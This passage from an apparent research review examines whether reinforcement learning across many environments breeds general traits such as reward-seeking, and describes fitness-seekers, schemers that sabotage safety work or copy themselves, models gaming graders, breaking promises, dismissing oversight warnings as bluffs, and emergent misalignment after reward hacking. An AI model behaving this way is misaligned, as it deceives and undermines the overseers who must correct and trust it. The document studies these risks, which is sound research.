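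Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found no such steady improvement in environments that show the model images. They assembled 200 puzzles and games, held out 30, and gave every run the same 7,680 training samples. The table shows the results on the held-out environments for a model with four billion weights.

| Training environments | Single-step score | Multi-step score |
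|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| 30, chosen at random within categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30, chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on all 170 environments made the model slightly worse at multi-step tasks than no training. The best set had only 30 environments, which the researchers chose to cover many abilities with little repetition and to avoid updates that pulled the model in opposite directions. Without the last condition, the selection grew to 34 environments and almost all of the advantage disappeared.

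The small training budget may account for part of the disagreement with the other studies. With 170 environments, each supplied only about 45 samples, compared with 256 when there were 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training. The study by He and colleagues used more than thirty times as many groups of attempts in each run. But the random set of 30 did no better overall than the full set, so budget alone cannot explain why the chosen set did so well. The chosen set also had an advantage, because the list of abilities used to select it came from all 200 environments, including the held-out ones.

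Images may also make mixing environments harder. When Zhu and colleagues converted one set of environments to text, a model trained on all of them together did 1.3% worse than models trained on each one separately. With images, the gap was 10.7%, though the tasks had the same rules.

Adding environments eventually brings smaller gains. In *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of generated environments grew from 0 to 1,978, with most of the gain coming from the first 500. This comparison is less controlled, since the larger collections may also have involved more training. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step also added more environments.

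*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 generated problems in four coding environments with training on 25,000 real contest problems. The generated set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered. The sets differ in more than the number of environments, so the variety of environments is only one possible reason.

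### The argument over uneven ability

In late 2025, several prominent figures argued that training models on chosen tasks makes them good at the kinds of work that were rewarded but leaves gaps elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that models improve sharply in and around domains with verifiable rewards but remain very uneven overall. Benchmarks are usually checkable too, so developers can build training environments that resemble them, and a high score may then be a poor guide to performance on other work.

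In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more extreme. Patel argued that developers would not need environments for every piece of office software if models learned as people do, since a new employee picks up a company's tools and customs on the job.

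One reply is that reinforcement learning teaches general ways of working. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes that worked examples supply low-level skills, while reinforcement learning teaches high-level behaviours that combine those skills and carry over to harder and less familiar tasks. Mehta and Chen reach a compatible conclusion after reading attempts side by side. In most of the cases they examined, the original model had acted before establishing what the task required, and training made it more likely to find, measure or test the relevant facts first. They chose these cases from tasks the trained models had newly solved, which favours this conclusion, but the changes in behaviour also appeared across all attempts.

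Another reply is that gaps exist but developers will fill them. If developers can build environments for most valuable work, a model with enough skills would be very useful even if it learned each one separately.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. That progress weakens the practical conclusion of the argument about uneven ability, because if AI research turns out to be nearly as trainable as mathematics, models could help build environments for the remaining gaps. It does not refute the argument itself, since mathematics is one of the easiest subjects in which to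 check an answer.

The experiments contradict the strongest claims on both sides, that skills stay where the model was rewarded and that reinforcement learning teaches a general ability to act. Practice with PDFs helped with office software, and puzzles helped with mathematics benchmarks. But practice in search and coding did not help DeepSeek's model with other tools, and coding gains did not reliably survive a change of harness. Skills carry over best when the new task calls for the same way of working and the model has the means to use it, even if the subject matter is quite different. The experiments don't settle whether motives carry over in the same way as skills.

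The fitted curves support Sutskever's point about the amount of practice. Adding environments does build general ability, but with an exponent of 0.44, each halving of the reducible loss takes nearly five times as many worlds. In mathematics and coding, the exponent for environments was slightly higher in larger models (0.38, 0.41 and 0.43 for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights), but these differences are within the margin of error. If the rise is real and continues, the leading models could gain more from each new environment than these experiments suggest. None of the studies measured how quickly people learn the same unfamiliar tools, so we can't tell from them how far models still fall short of Patel's new employee.

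## Why a general trait may win across many environments

A model trained with PDFs learned to look facts up, and it also did this in office software that wasn't part of the training. Some alignment researchers expect motives to carry over in the same way. Their main example is reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will reward can help in any environment with a grader.

### How a pattern of thought gains influence

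The argument builds on the *behavioral selection model*, an account of how training shapes an AI's motives. It treats the AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern can be very narrow, such as one in an example from the researcher Alex Turner that works an AI's gripper whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would often act differently without it. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that alignment research needs to describe AIs in terms of such patterns because these descriptions correspond better to what training changes.

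Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. Some patterns are motives, which in this account means they make the model more likely to take whatever actions it predicts will bring about a particular result. That result can be as small as closing every open bracket, so a motive need not involve a long-term plan.

We can predict how a motive will fare by asking how the AI would act on it and how much reward those actions would earn. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants to write working code would earn most of this reward but lose some whenever a test is wrong. In the earlier pandas task, the hidden test accepted only the developers' own wording for a warning. An agent that wants to write a clear warning has no reason to use that wording, but one that wants to pass the tests might try to recall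 how the pandas developers phrased it. When graders have faults, the motive that the AI's developers intended is therefore usually not the one that earns the most reward.

Training can also strengthen an AI's desire for something that merely accompanies reward. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing the tests, it gets as much reward as an AI that wants to pass them. If it can edit the file, it may do that instead, but the edit brings no reward unless it also changes the reward used in training.

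Which motive a model learns depends both on how much reward the motive earns and on how likely it was to begin with, which depends on pretraining and on how easily a network can represent it. These two factors combine roughly as evidence and prior belief do in Bayesian statistics. Current models do not behave as if training had found the best-rewarded motive. Many probably finish training without ever trying some exploits that would have earned more reward.

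### Three kinds of motive that earn the most reward

Under the behavioral selection model, fitness-seekers, schemers and AIs with a patchwork of local motives could all earn close to the maximum reward, even though they are very different kinds of AI.

A *fitness-seeker* pursues its own selection, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several varieties. A reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward. Another variety cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow that action, with later ones usually counting for less. Language models typically receive a single reward at the end of an attempt, so these two varieties would normally behave identically. They could behave differently if an attempt earned several rewards, or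 if the training algorithm limited the updates for some actions and not others.

A third variety, the influence-seeker, wants to influence how the deployed model behaves, even if it gets less reward during training. Developers could in principle distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even though it knows the developers may then not release it, while an influence-seeker should decline to avoid detection. The test works only if the model believes the offer. Redwood Research warns that removing the reward-seekers caught by such tests could leave developers with influence-seekers, which are harder to detect.

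A *schemer* wants something it can get only after training, such as long-term power, and earns reward because reward helps it stay in use. Its aims may sometimes lead it to give up influence, for example by deliberately doing poor work on safety research or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Training or its developers may then remove it.

The remaining possibility is a patchwork of local motives, each active only where it is useful. The AI might have a motive to pass tests when coding, to please the judge when chatting, and to keep to the required format when summarising. Some patches could be simple rules with no goal behind them. This is close to what *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* calls a conditional policy.

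If a schemer, a fitness-seeker and a patchwork of habits all earn the same reward, reward alone cannot determine which one training produces. There are many possible long-term goals, and almost any of them could lead to scheming, so a count of possible motives favours schemers. However, a schemer has to work out each time that reward serves its later goal. If seeking reward is always the right answer during training, the part of the network that considers alternatives is never useful, and training may gradually remove it, leaving a fitness-seeker. A patchwork is faster, because using a habit suited to the task takes less reasoning than working out how to earn reward from scratch. But an AI with a general motive could also use such habits for routine work and reason about its aim only when they fail.

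### The argument against a patchwork

The main argument against a patchwork is that when training reaches an environment for which the model has no suitable patch, a model with a general motive to earn reward may already know what to do. If the general motive and the patches compete within one network, attempts guided by the general motive will score higher there, and the update will strengthen it. The general motive gains strength this way in every new environment, whereas each patch gains strength only in its own.

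Language models learn text in a comparable way. Training on a passage improves the model's prediction of that passage, but it also strengthens knowledge of grammar and the world that helps it predict millions of others. This general knowledge receives more reinforcement overall, and larger models rely on it more.

This argument requires the incentives to vary, not just the tasks. If developers use only a fixed reward model and a few other kinds of grader, a patchwork with one motive per grader could earn the maximum reward. Large collections of environments may well be like this. If most of DeepSeek's 1,827 generated environments have graders like the one for trip planning, a motive to satisfy whatever constraints the task states would work in nearly all of them. The number of environments can therefore be much larger than the number of separate motives a patchwork needs.

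A general motive also has to appear before training can reinforce it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises that exploration determines which motives are tested against the reward. If a model never thinks about its grader, training cannot reinforce doing so, even if it would increase the model's reward.

### Two routes to the same reward

*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, turns this reasoning into equations. It divides attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about earning reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it does not. The average reward is then

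R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the *local skill*, because the ordinary habits that produce it may not work in other environments. The difference s − l is the *skill gap*. If the model seeks reward in 1% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the rest, its average reward is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.402.

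Training can raise R by changing any of the three quantities. *Physics of RL* represents each one by an underlying score that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts into a number between 0 and 1. If training follows the gradient of R, the pushes on the three scores are:

| What training changes | Push on its score | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of reward-seeking | p(1 − p)(s − l) | 0.002 |
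| Reward-seeking skill | p·s(1 − s) | 0.0024 |
| Local skill | (1 − p)·l(1 − l) | 0.24 |

Each push is then multiplied by a *learnability*, the speed at which the network can change that quantity. With equal learnabilities, the push on local skill starts out about 120 times as strong as the push towards reward-seeking, because 99% of attempts practise the local skill. As that skill improves, the advantage of reward-seeking shrinks away, and so does the push towards it. In a single environment, a slight initial advantage is therefore usually not enough to turn the model into a reward-seeker.

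Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment in two ways. The initial gap may be large and the local skill slow to improve, so reward-seeking becomes common before the gap closes. Or there may be no gap at first, but the model gets better at reward-seeking so quickly that one opens. For instance, reasoning about the grader might lead the model to try effective strategies it would not have tried otherwise.

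Faulty graders can create a skill gap. When hidden tests reject reasonable repairs, as in many SWE-Gym tasks, an attempt based on what the tests probably check is more likely to pass than one based on the request. If the grader accepts all correct work and nothing else, reasoning about the grader may add little.

### The critical number of environments

When a model trains in several environments, an update in one also affects the others. *Physics of RL* assigns each of the three quantities its own rate of transfer. If the model reasons about the grader more often in coding, it may also do so more often in office work, though by a smaller amount. Skill at reward-seeking and local skill may carry over as well.

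In the simplest case, there are N identical environments, and the same fraction k of each one's push carries over to every other. The total push on a quantity in any one environment is then 1 + (N − 1)k times what it would be alone. If the tendency to seek reward carries over completely and local skill doesn't carry over at all, 100 environments multiply the push towards reward-seeking by 100 and leave the push on local skill unchanged. In the example, the two pushes are then almost equal at the start, at 0.20 for reward-seeking and 0.24 for local skill.

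*Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after long training. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor.

This follows from the equations in the table. When p is small, the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to p, and so is the effect of that push on p. Reward-seeking therefore grows very slowly at first, and the time it needs to take off is roughly inversely proportional to its starting rate. Meanwhile, local skill closes the gap at a pace that hardly depends on p. If the starting rate is ten times lower, reward-seeking needs about ten times as strong a push to take off before the gap closes, and so about ten times as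 many environments. With the numbers in the example, and with reward-seeking skill held at 60% for simplicity, the critical number of environments is a little over 300 for a starting rate of 1% and a little over 3,000 for 0.1%.

These numbers are illustrations and don't estimate how many environments a real run would need. They depend entirely on the assumed skills and on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over fully. If it carried over at a tenth of its strength, the critical number of environments would be about ten times higher.

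*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments whose starting rates, skills and learnabilities vary at random. Each environment has a position in an abstract space, and influence between environments weakens with distance. The critical number again rose as the starting rate fell, with a similar slope across three arrangements of the environments. The author scaled the distances in each arrangement to put the critical number in a convenient range, so only the slopes are informative.

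The simulation results depend mostly on the assumptions that reward-seeking has an average advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as local skills do. If local skills carried over better, adding environments would strengthen them faster than it strengthened reward-seeking. That is possible, because guessing what a Python checker tests and guessing what a judge of web design likes may be quite different skills, and the results in the previous section show that ordinary habits can also spread widely.

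### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic:

- Every attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, and one number captures the tendency in each environment.
- The effects of different environments simply add up.
- Getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help reward-seeking attempts at the same task, or the other way round.
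- The model trains on all environments in parallel. The author tried a curriculum and found no qualitative difference.

The most serious problem is probably the lack of a link between the two kinds of skill. A model that has worked out what the hidden tests check still has to write code that passes them. As the post acknowledges, if ordinary practice also helped reward-seeking attempts, the gap would close less easily and reward-seeking would be more likely to win.

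A commenter argued instead that if reward-seeking relies on local skill in each environment, the extra reasoning about the grader may help too little to be worthwhile, and training should simply develop the local skill. The toy model doesn't penalise this extra reasoning, but real runs often do, since developers penalise long answers and reasoning about the grader makes an answer longer. The commenter also noted that a network's limited capacity could favour a general strategy, which might perform as well as a thousand separate skills for a thousand environments while using less of that capacity.

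Other comments questioned whether the equations describe reward-seeking specifically. They argued that generality cannot define reward-seeking, because arithmetic also carries over between many environments and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The author agreed and expected most useful abstract reasoning to be general in the same way. The equations don't specify whether the model thinks about graders or rewards, so p could equally stand for the share of attempts in which the model does arithmetic or checks its work.

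Another commenter argued that the post merges the question of whether the AI plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as something it can change. Suppose an AI's reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. An AI that plans ahead might force the user to exercise if it treats the reward formula as fixed, or alter its own reward signal if it treats the formula as changeable. An AI could also develop either behaviour by trial and error, without planning. The author's distinction is whether the AI thinks about the grading process and optimises for the result. This doesn't settle how dangerous a reward-seeker would be, since one that aimed for what a good grader would reward might behave well.

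*Physics of RL* proposes testing the model in small experiments first, because existing training runs are too complicated to check individual assumptions. Researchers would choose or adjust environments so that reasoning about reward gives an advantage, and first train a language model on examples of such reasoning so that it occurs often enough to study. They would then train copies of the model in single environments and measure how far the tendency and the skills carry over to other environments. Finally, they would train on several environments at once and check whether reward-seeking could win from a lower starting rate, as the equations predict.

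### Why the starting rate matters so much

The dependence on starting rates appears even in a single environment. The research group Geodesic analysed a policy with three possible actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Whichever of the two starts out more likely becomes increasingly likely relative to the other as training continues, because ordinary gradient training strengthens common responses faster than rare ones even when their advantages are equal. When training uses small samples, chance can decide the outcome, since two equally likely actions soon become unequal if one happens to appear more often in the first few steps.

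This effect can temporarily protect a model from learning an exploit. In one of Geodesic's cases, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while an exploit always earns 1. Suppose the model starts by using the exploit 2% of the time, making an honest attempt 30% of the time, and otherwise taking a useless action that earns 0. The average reward is 0.26, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.74 and the honest attempt has an advantage of 0.54. Multiplying each advantage by how often the action occurs gives about 0.015 for the exploit and 0.16 for the honest attempt. Training therefore initially strengthens honest attempts about eleven times as much as the exploit, even though the exploit earns more each time it is used.

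The protection ends once the useless actions have disappeared. If 98% of attempts are honest and 2% use the exploit, the average reward is 0.804. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so each update moves the model towards the exploit. In Geodesic's equations, continued training always ends at the best-rewarded action, but a run may stop long before that.

The same analysis applies to motives that produce identical behaviour in training. Geodesic considered two motives that lead to success equally often in training, but outside it one continues to do the task and the other fails. Training raised the success rate at exactly the same pace whatever their starting proportions, so nobody could have told the runs apart by their scores. Only the runs that began with more of the good motive turned out well outside training.

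Geodesic modelled a single task and left several tasks to future work. Together, its result and *Physics of RL* suggest that a variety of environments should favour general motives over local ones but not determine which general motive wins. If wanting to please the grader and wanting to do the task properly earn the same reward everywhere, the one that was more common after pretraining and supervised training has the advantage, so variety can strengthen a good motive as easily as a bad one.

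### Breaking down a change in a trait

These toy models assume particular equations for how traits grow. A more general approach is to take an actual update and ask where the change in a trait came from. For a run that follows the weighted sum of rewards J, the effect of a small step on the trait's rate in environment i can be worked out from the formula for R. Let α_j be the share of environment j. By the product rule, the change in p_i is proportional to

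Σ_j α_j [ (s_j − l_j) ∇p_i·∇p_j + p_j ∇p_i·∇s_j + (1 − p_j) ∇p_i·∇l_j ]

Here s and l are the average rewards of attempts with and without a given trait. The dot between two gradients means their dot product, which is positive if changing the weights to raise one quantity also raises the other.

The part with s_j − l_j is direct selection. If attempts with the trait score higher in environment j, and making the trait more common there also makes it more common in environment i, the trait spreads to i. The two other parts are side effects. Learning to do the task better, with or without the trait, may change how often the trait appears. A model that gets better at debugging might also start to think more about hidden tests, even if those thoughts never raised its score. *Physics of RL* sets these side effects to zero. They may be large in a real network, because the same weights serve many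 purposes.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), a formal framework for measuring pressures of this kind. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They want to know which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can deal with the cause of a misaligned trait. So far, people have mostly made qualitative arguments about these questions, and TSD offers quantities for comparing and testing those arguments. Apollo Research reports that the framework held up in experiments across different training pipelines and models.

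TSD predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The product-rule formula above is only an illustration and not Apollo Research's formalism, but simple arithmetic shows how such a prediction can arise. Suppose a run has 1,000 units of training to divide among its environments, and a general trait earns as much reward in each of them as a local habit does. The trait carries over between environments at half strength, and local habits do not carry over:

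| Number of environments | Training behind each local habit | Training behind the general trait in each environment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 + half of 900 = 550 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 + half of 990 = 505 | 50.5 |

The general trait loses almost half of its support as the number of environments grows from 1 to 100. It gains on local habits only because their support falls much faster. Variety at fixed compute therefore helps a general trait mainly by leaving local habits undertrained. If ten units are enough to learn a good local habit, this advantage may never matter. In *Physics of RL*, total training grows because each added environment brings its own, but the result again depends on how learning the general trait compares with learning local habits.

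Breaking down a change after the fact is easier than predicting it. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) makes this point about the Price equation, biologists' formula for changes in a trait, by calling it an "accounting correspondence" and not an independent law. Such a formula can predict changes only if somebody can measure its terms early and those terms stay fairly stable.

Soubki and colleagues tested how much early measurements can predict about training. They trained a language model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics and tracked features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler components. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active. However, all of them levelled off after three to five steps, while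 the model's accuracy kept improving. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore indicated the direction of its change, but not the size or later course. The experiment used only one environment, so it provides no evidence on whether features spread between environments.

### The reply from shard theory

Turner argues that reward shapes a trained AI's habits and does not naturally become what the AI wants. If an AI picks up trash and receives a reward, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The AI need not have been thinking about reward, and the update does not make it start. *Shard theory*, which Turner helped to develop, describes the result as a collection of *shards*, which are context-dependent influences on decisions that grew out of past reinforcement. An AI trained this way might care about clean rooms,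 working code and satisfied users without caring about reward.

The behavioral selection model is consistent with this description of the update. A patchwork of shards is one of its three well-rewarded outcomes, and *Physics of RL* agrees that even infinitely long training need not produce a reward-seeker, since a model could, in the extreme, memorise good actions for every training environment. The disagreement is about what happens when some attempts include thoughts about reward. Language models' training text includes material about reinforcement learning, and researchers have already seen this kind of reasoning emerge during training without anyone intending it. If attempts that include such thoughts score higher, the update strengthens the thoughts along with everything else that led to the reward.

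Shard theorists can reply that reasoning about reward seldom increases reward enough to matter. A model that can already repair a bug gains nothing by first reasoning about who will grade the repair. Doing so takes time and may lead it to misjudge a grader that would have accepted honest work. As local habits improve, reasoning about reward makes a difference in fewer attempts. This is the closing of the skill gap described in *Physics of RL*, and it happens fastest when habits take little training to learn. The counter-argument about new environments applies only while training keeps presenting tasks for which the model has no adequate habit, as it does when developers push their models towards ever harder tasks.

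Reward-seeking could also become general across training environments without extending beyond them. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) suggests that models which follow automated graders to the letter may do so mainly when they expect an automated grader, and pay more attention to the purpose of a request when a person will judge the result. Such a model would have one motive for thousands of environments and another for ordinary use, and the separation would depend on how well it could tell the two apart. Puria therefore worries that removing general knowledge about graders from a model's training text to discourage reward-seeking might weaken this separation and spread literal-minded compliance to work for people. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, but offers it as an example of how poorly researchers can predict which motive an intervention will strengthen. Not every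 run with verifiable rewards produces measurable reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for it in one open model and did not find it.

The argument from variety also applies to desirable traits. Establishing the facts before acting helps in work with charts, documents and office software, and Mehta and Chen found that models did this more often after training. The formula for R can be applied to careful checking instead of reward-seeking, using the starting rate, skill gap and transfer for careful checking. Careful checking has some advantages over reward-seeking, since it starts out fairly common because pretraining text is full of people checking their work, and it helps even when the grader is flawless.

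Reward-seeking has an advantage over careful checking mainly where the grader rewards something other than good work, and developers can reduce that advantage by fixing the grader. In the moto task, guessing at the hidden tests was the best available strategy until Zhang and colleagues added the missing error message to the request, after which careful reading was enough.

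## Experiments on traits that spread between environments

A model that has learned to guess at hidden tests in one environment may keep doing so in others. Researchers have looked for this kind of spread in several traits, including siding with the grader and honesty in medical advice. Some traits appeared in most of the settings they examined, others mainly in settings that resembled the training.

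### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

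The experiments used *synthetic document finetuning* rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise a test. In one trial that used a prompt, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward it for doing so. In synthetic document finetuning, a model trains on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat a false claim as true. The documents describe what somebody prefers but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

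If documents teach a model the false belief that graders prefer double quotes around text in Python code, and the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of each model. One learned that graders prefer double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the rate of double quotes in the first copy minus the rate in the second, so it is positive if the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. Python treats both kinds of quote the same way, so neither choice makes the code better.

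Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model. All four came from one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The tests covered three style choices and four parties: graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation. Testing every pair of parties in both directions took 36 copies of each checkpoint, each trained on about 9,200 documents. The copies then completed 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these involve an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

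Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the last checkpoint sided with the grader more than the first did, whichever of the other three parties the documents set against the grader. The researchers put the probability of an increase above 99.9% for each of the three. Preferences among those three parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but uncertain on ordinary programming exercises. When an ethical dilemma accompanied the code, preference probably shifted slightly from the grader towards the user.

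The researchers also wrote documents in which graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others with the roles reversed. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
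|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed graders wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed they did not. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning, which could have exaggerated the trend. The grader gap still grew when the researchers counted only attempts that recalled the claims correctly, but at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten added tasks did so. To test the method, the researchers trained three other models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

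Two other models provide better evidence that a narrow exploit can come with a broader trait. Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model sided with the grader on whether to build lists with a loop or in a single expression. On average, this measure rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. A habit of editing test files would not by itself explain a change in how the models build lists.

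These results favour the view that one trait spreads across tasks over the view that each task produces a separate habit. The results from the regulatory report task suggest that the trait may not be confined to coding. However, the results cannot show whether the variety of environments caused the trait to spread. OpenAI has not published the mixture used in the o3 run, and the researchers had no matching run with fewer environments. Later checkpoints had also received more training of every kind. Testing Trait Selection Decomposition's prediction about variety would require several runs with equal compute and different numbers of environments.

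A general trait may also involve recognising particular environments. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of Claude Fable 5 distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not. This distinction grew during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward. One motive can therefore produce different behaviour in each environment, which from the outside would look much like a set of separate habits.

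### A hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test on checkpoints from capabilities training. The instructions call for one kind of number, but a stray hint in the prompt indicates that another kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3 did.

The hint's meaning mattered more than its exact wording. Over training, the model increasingly pursued the number when the hint called it a "score" or "grade", but did not pursue it when the hint called it a "cost" or "loss". The late checkpoint also decoded and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. This is unlikely to be a habit learned in one environment, since few environments would reward a model for decoding such a hint.

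The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some attempts, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

The lower rate in the released o3 suggests that later safety training helped. The post argues that this training did not fully remove the tendency, and that the rate fell partly because o3 recognises alignment tests. If so, safety training weakened the behaviour and also made it depend on whether o3 recognises that it is being tested.

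In the comments, people disagreed about the late checkpoint's motive. One commenter argued that a schemer would avoid such an obvious trap. The author replied that training had not yet penalized the checkpoint for looking misaligned, so even a model with long-term aims might have taken the reward. The experiment shows that the model's concern with reward had become fairly general, but not why the model cared about reward.

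### Cheating that spread and then retreated

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in many unrelated settings, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this can happen in realistic reinforcement learning. According to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic first trained models on text about reward hacks, then in environments that allowed such hacks. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

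Anthropic then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misbehaviour to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acts as an agent.

The two stages support different readings. When cheating on tests led to sabotage, something general had spread from the environments that rewarded cheating. After the chat training, the model behaved well in conversation and badly in some agent tasks, which fits the definition of a conditional policy. If one disposition had governed both settings, removing it from chat should have removed most of it from agent tasks too. A smaller share of the bad behaviour remained on other tests, so some of the good behaviour probably carried over.

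A small amount of cheating at the start may be enough for cheating to spread between environments. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks it. When 1% of the worked examples contained cheating, models learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original domain. This agrees with the toy models in which a trait's starting rate largely determines whether it takes over.

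### Permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions during training so that they allow or request the unwanted behaviour, and developers then use the model without those instructions. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission does not necessarily learn to cheat against people's wishes. Dubiński and colleagues report that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiment, and that Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude.

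Inoculation is meant to create a niche, with the special instructions marking its boundary, but behaviour learned inside the niche can also appear outside it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions included a request for the same unusual answer format. When the researchers later asked the model its name and requested that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.

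The training was then repeated with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction at test time, seven of ten trained models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of responses. With it, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the behaviour up to 90% of the time in others.

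Two later papers examine which prompts bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it produces internal activity similar to that produced by the original instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the marker, but related cues still brought the misbehaviour back.

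Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their results may overstate the problem for methods like Anthropic's. They separately tested two features of reinforcement learning, training on the model's own text and training on written reasoning, using models that learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the original instruction, GPT-4.1 misbehaved in 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions after learning from another model's text, and in 11.6% after learning from its own. For a DeepSeek model, including written reasoning in the training text reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Learning from its own reasoning may therefore help a model connect the behaviour with the permission.

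Changing a model's general beliefs about cheating may do less to prevent emergent misalignment than giving it permission to cheat in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

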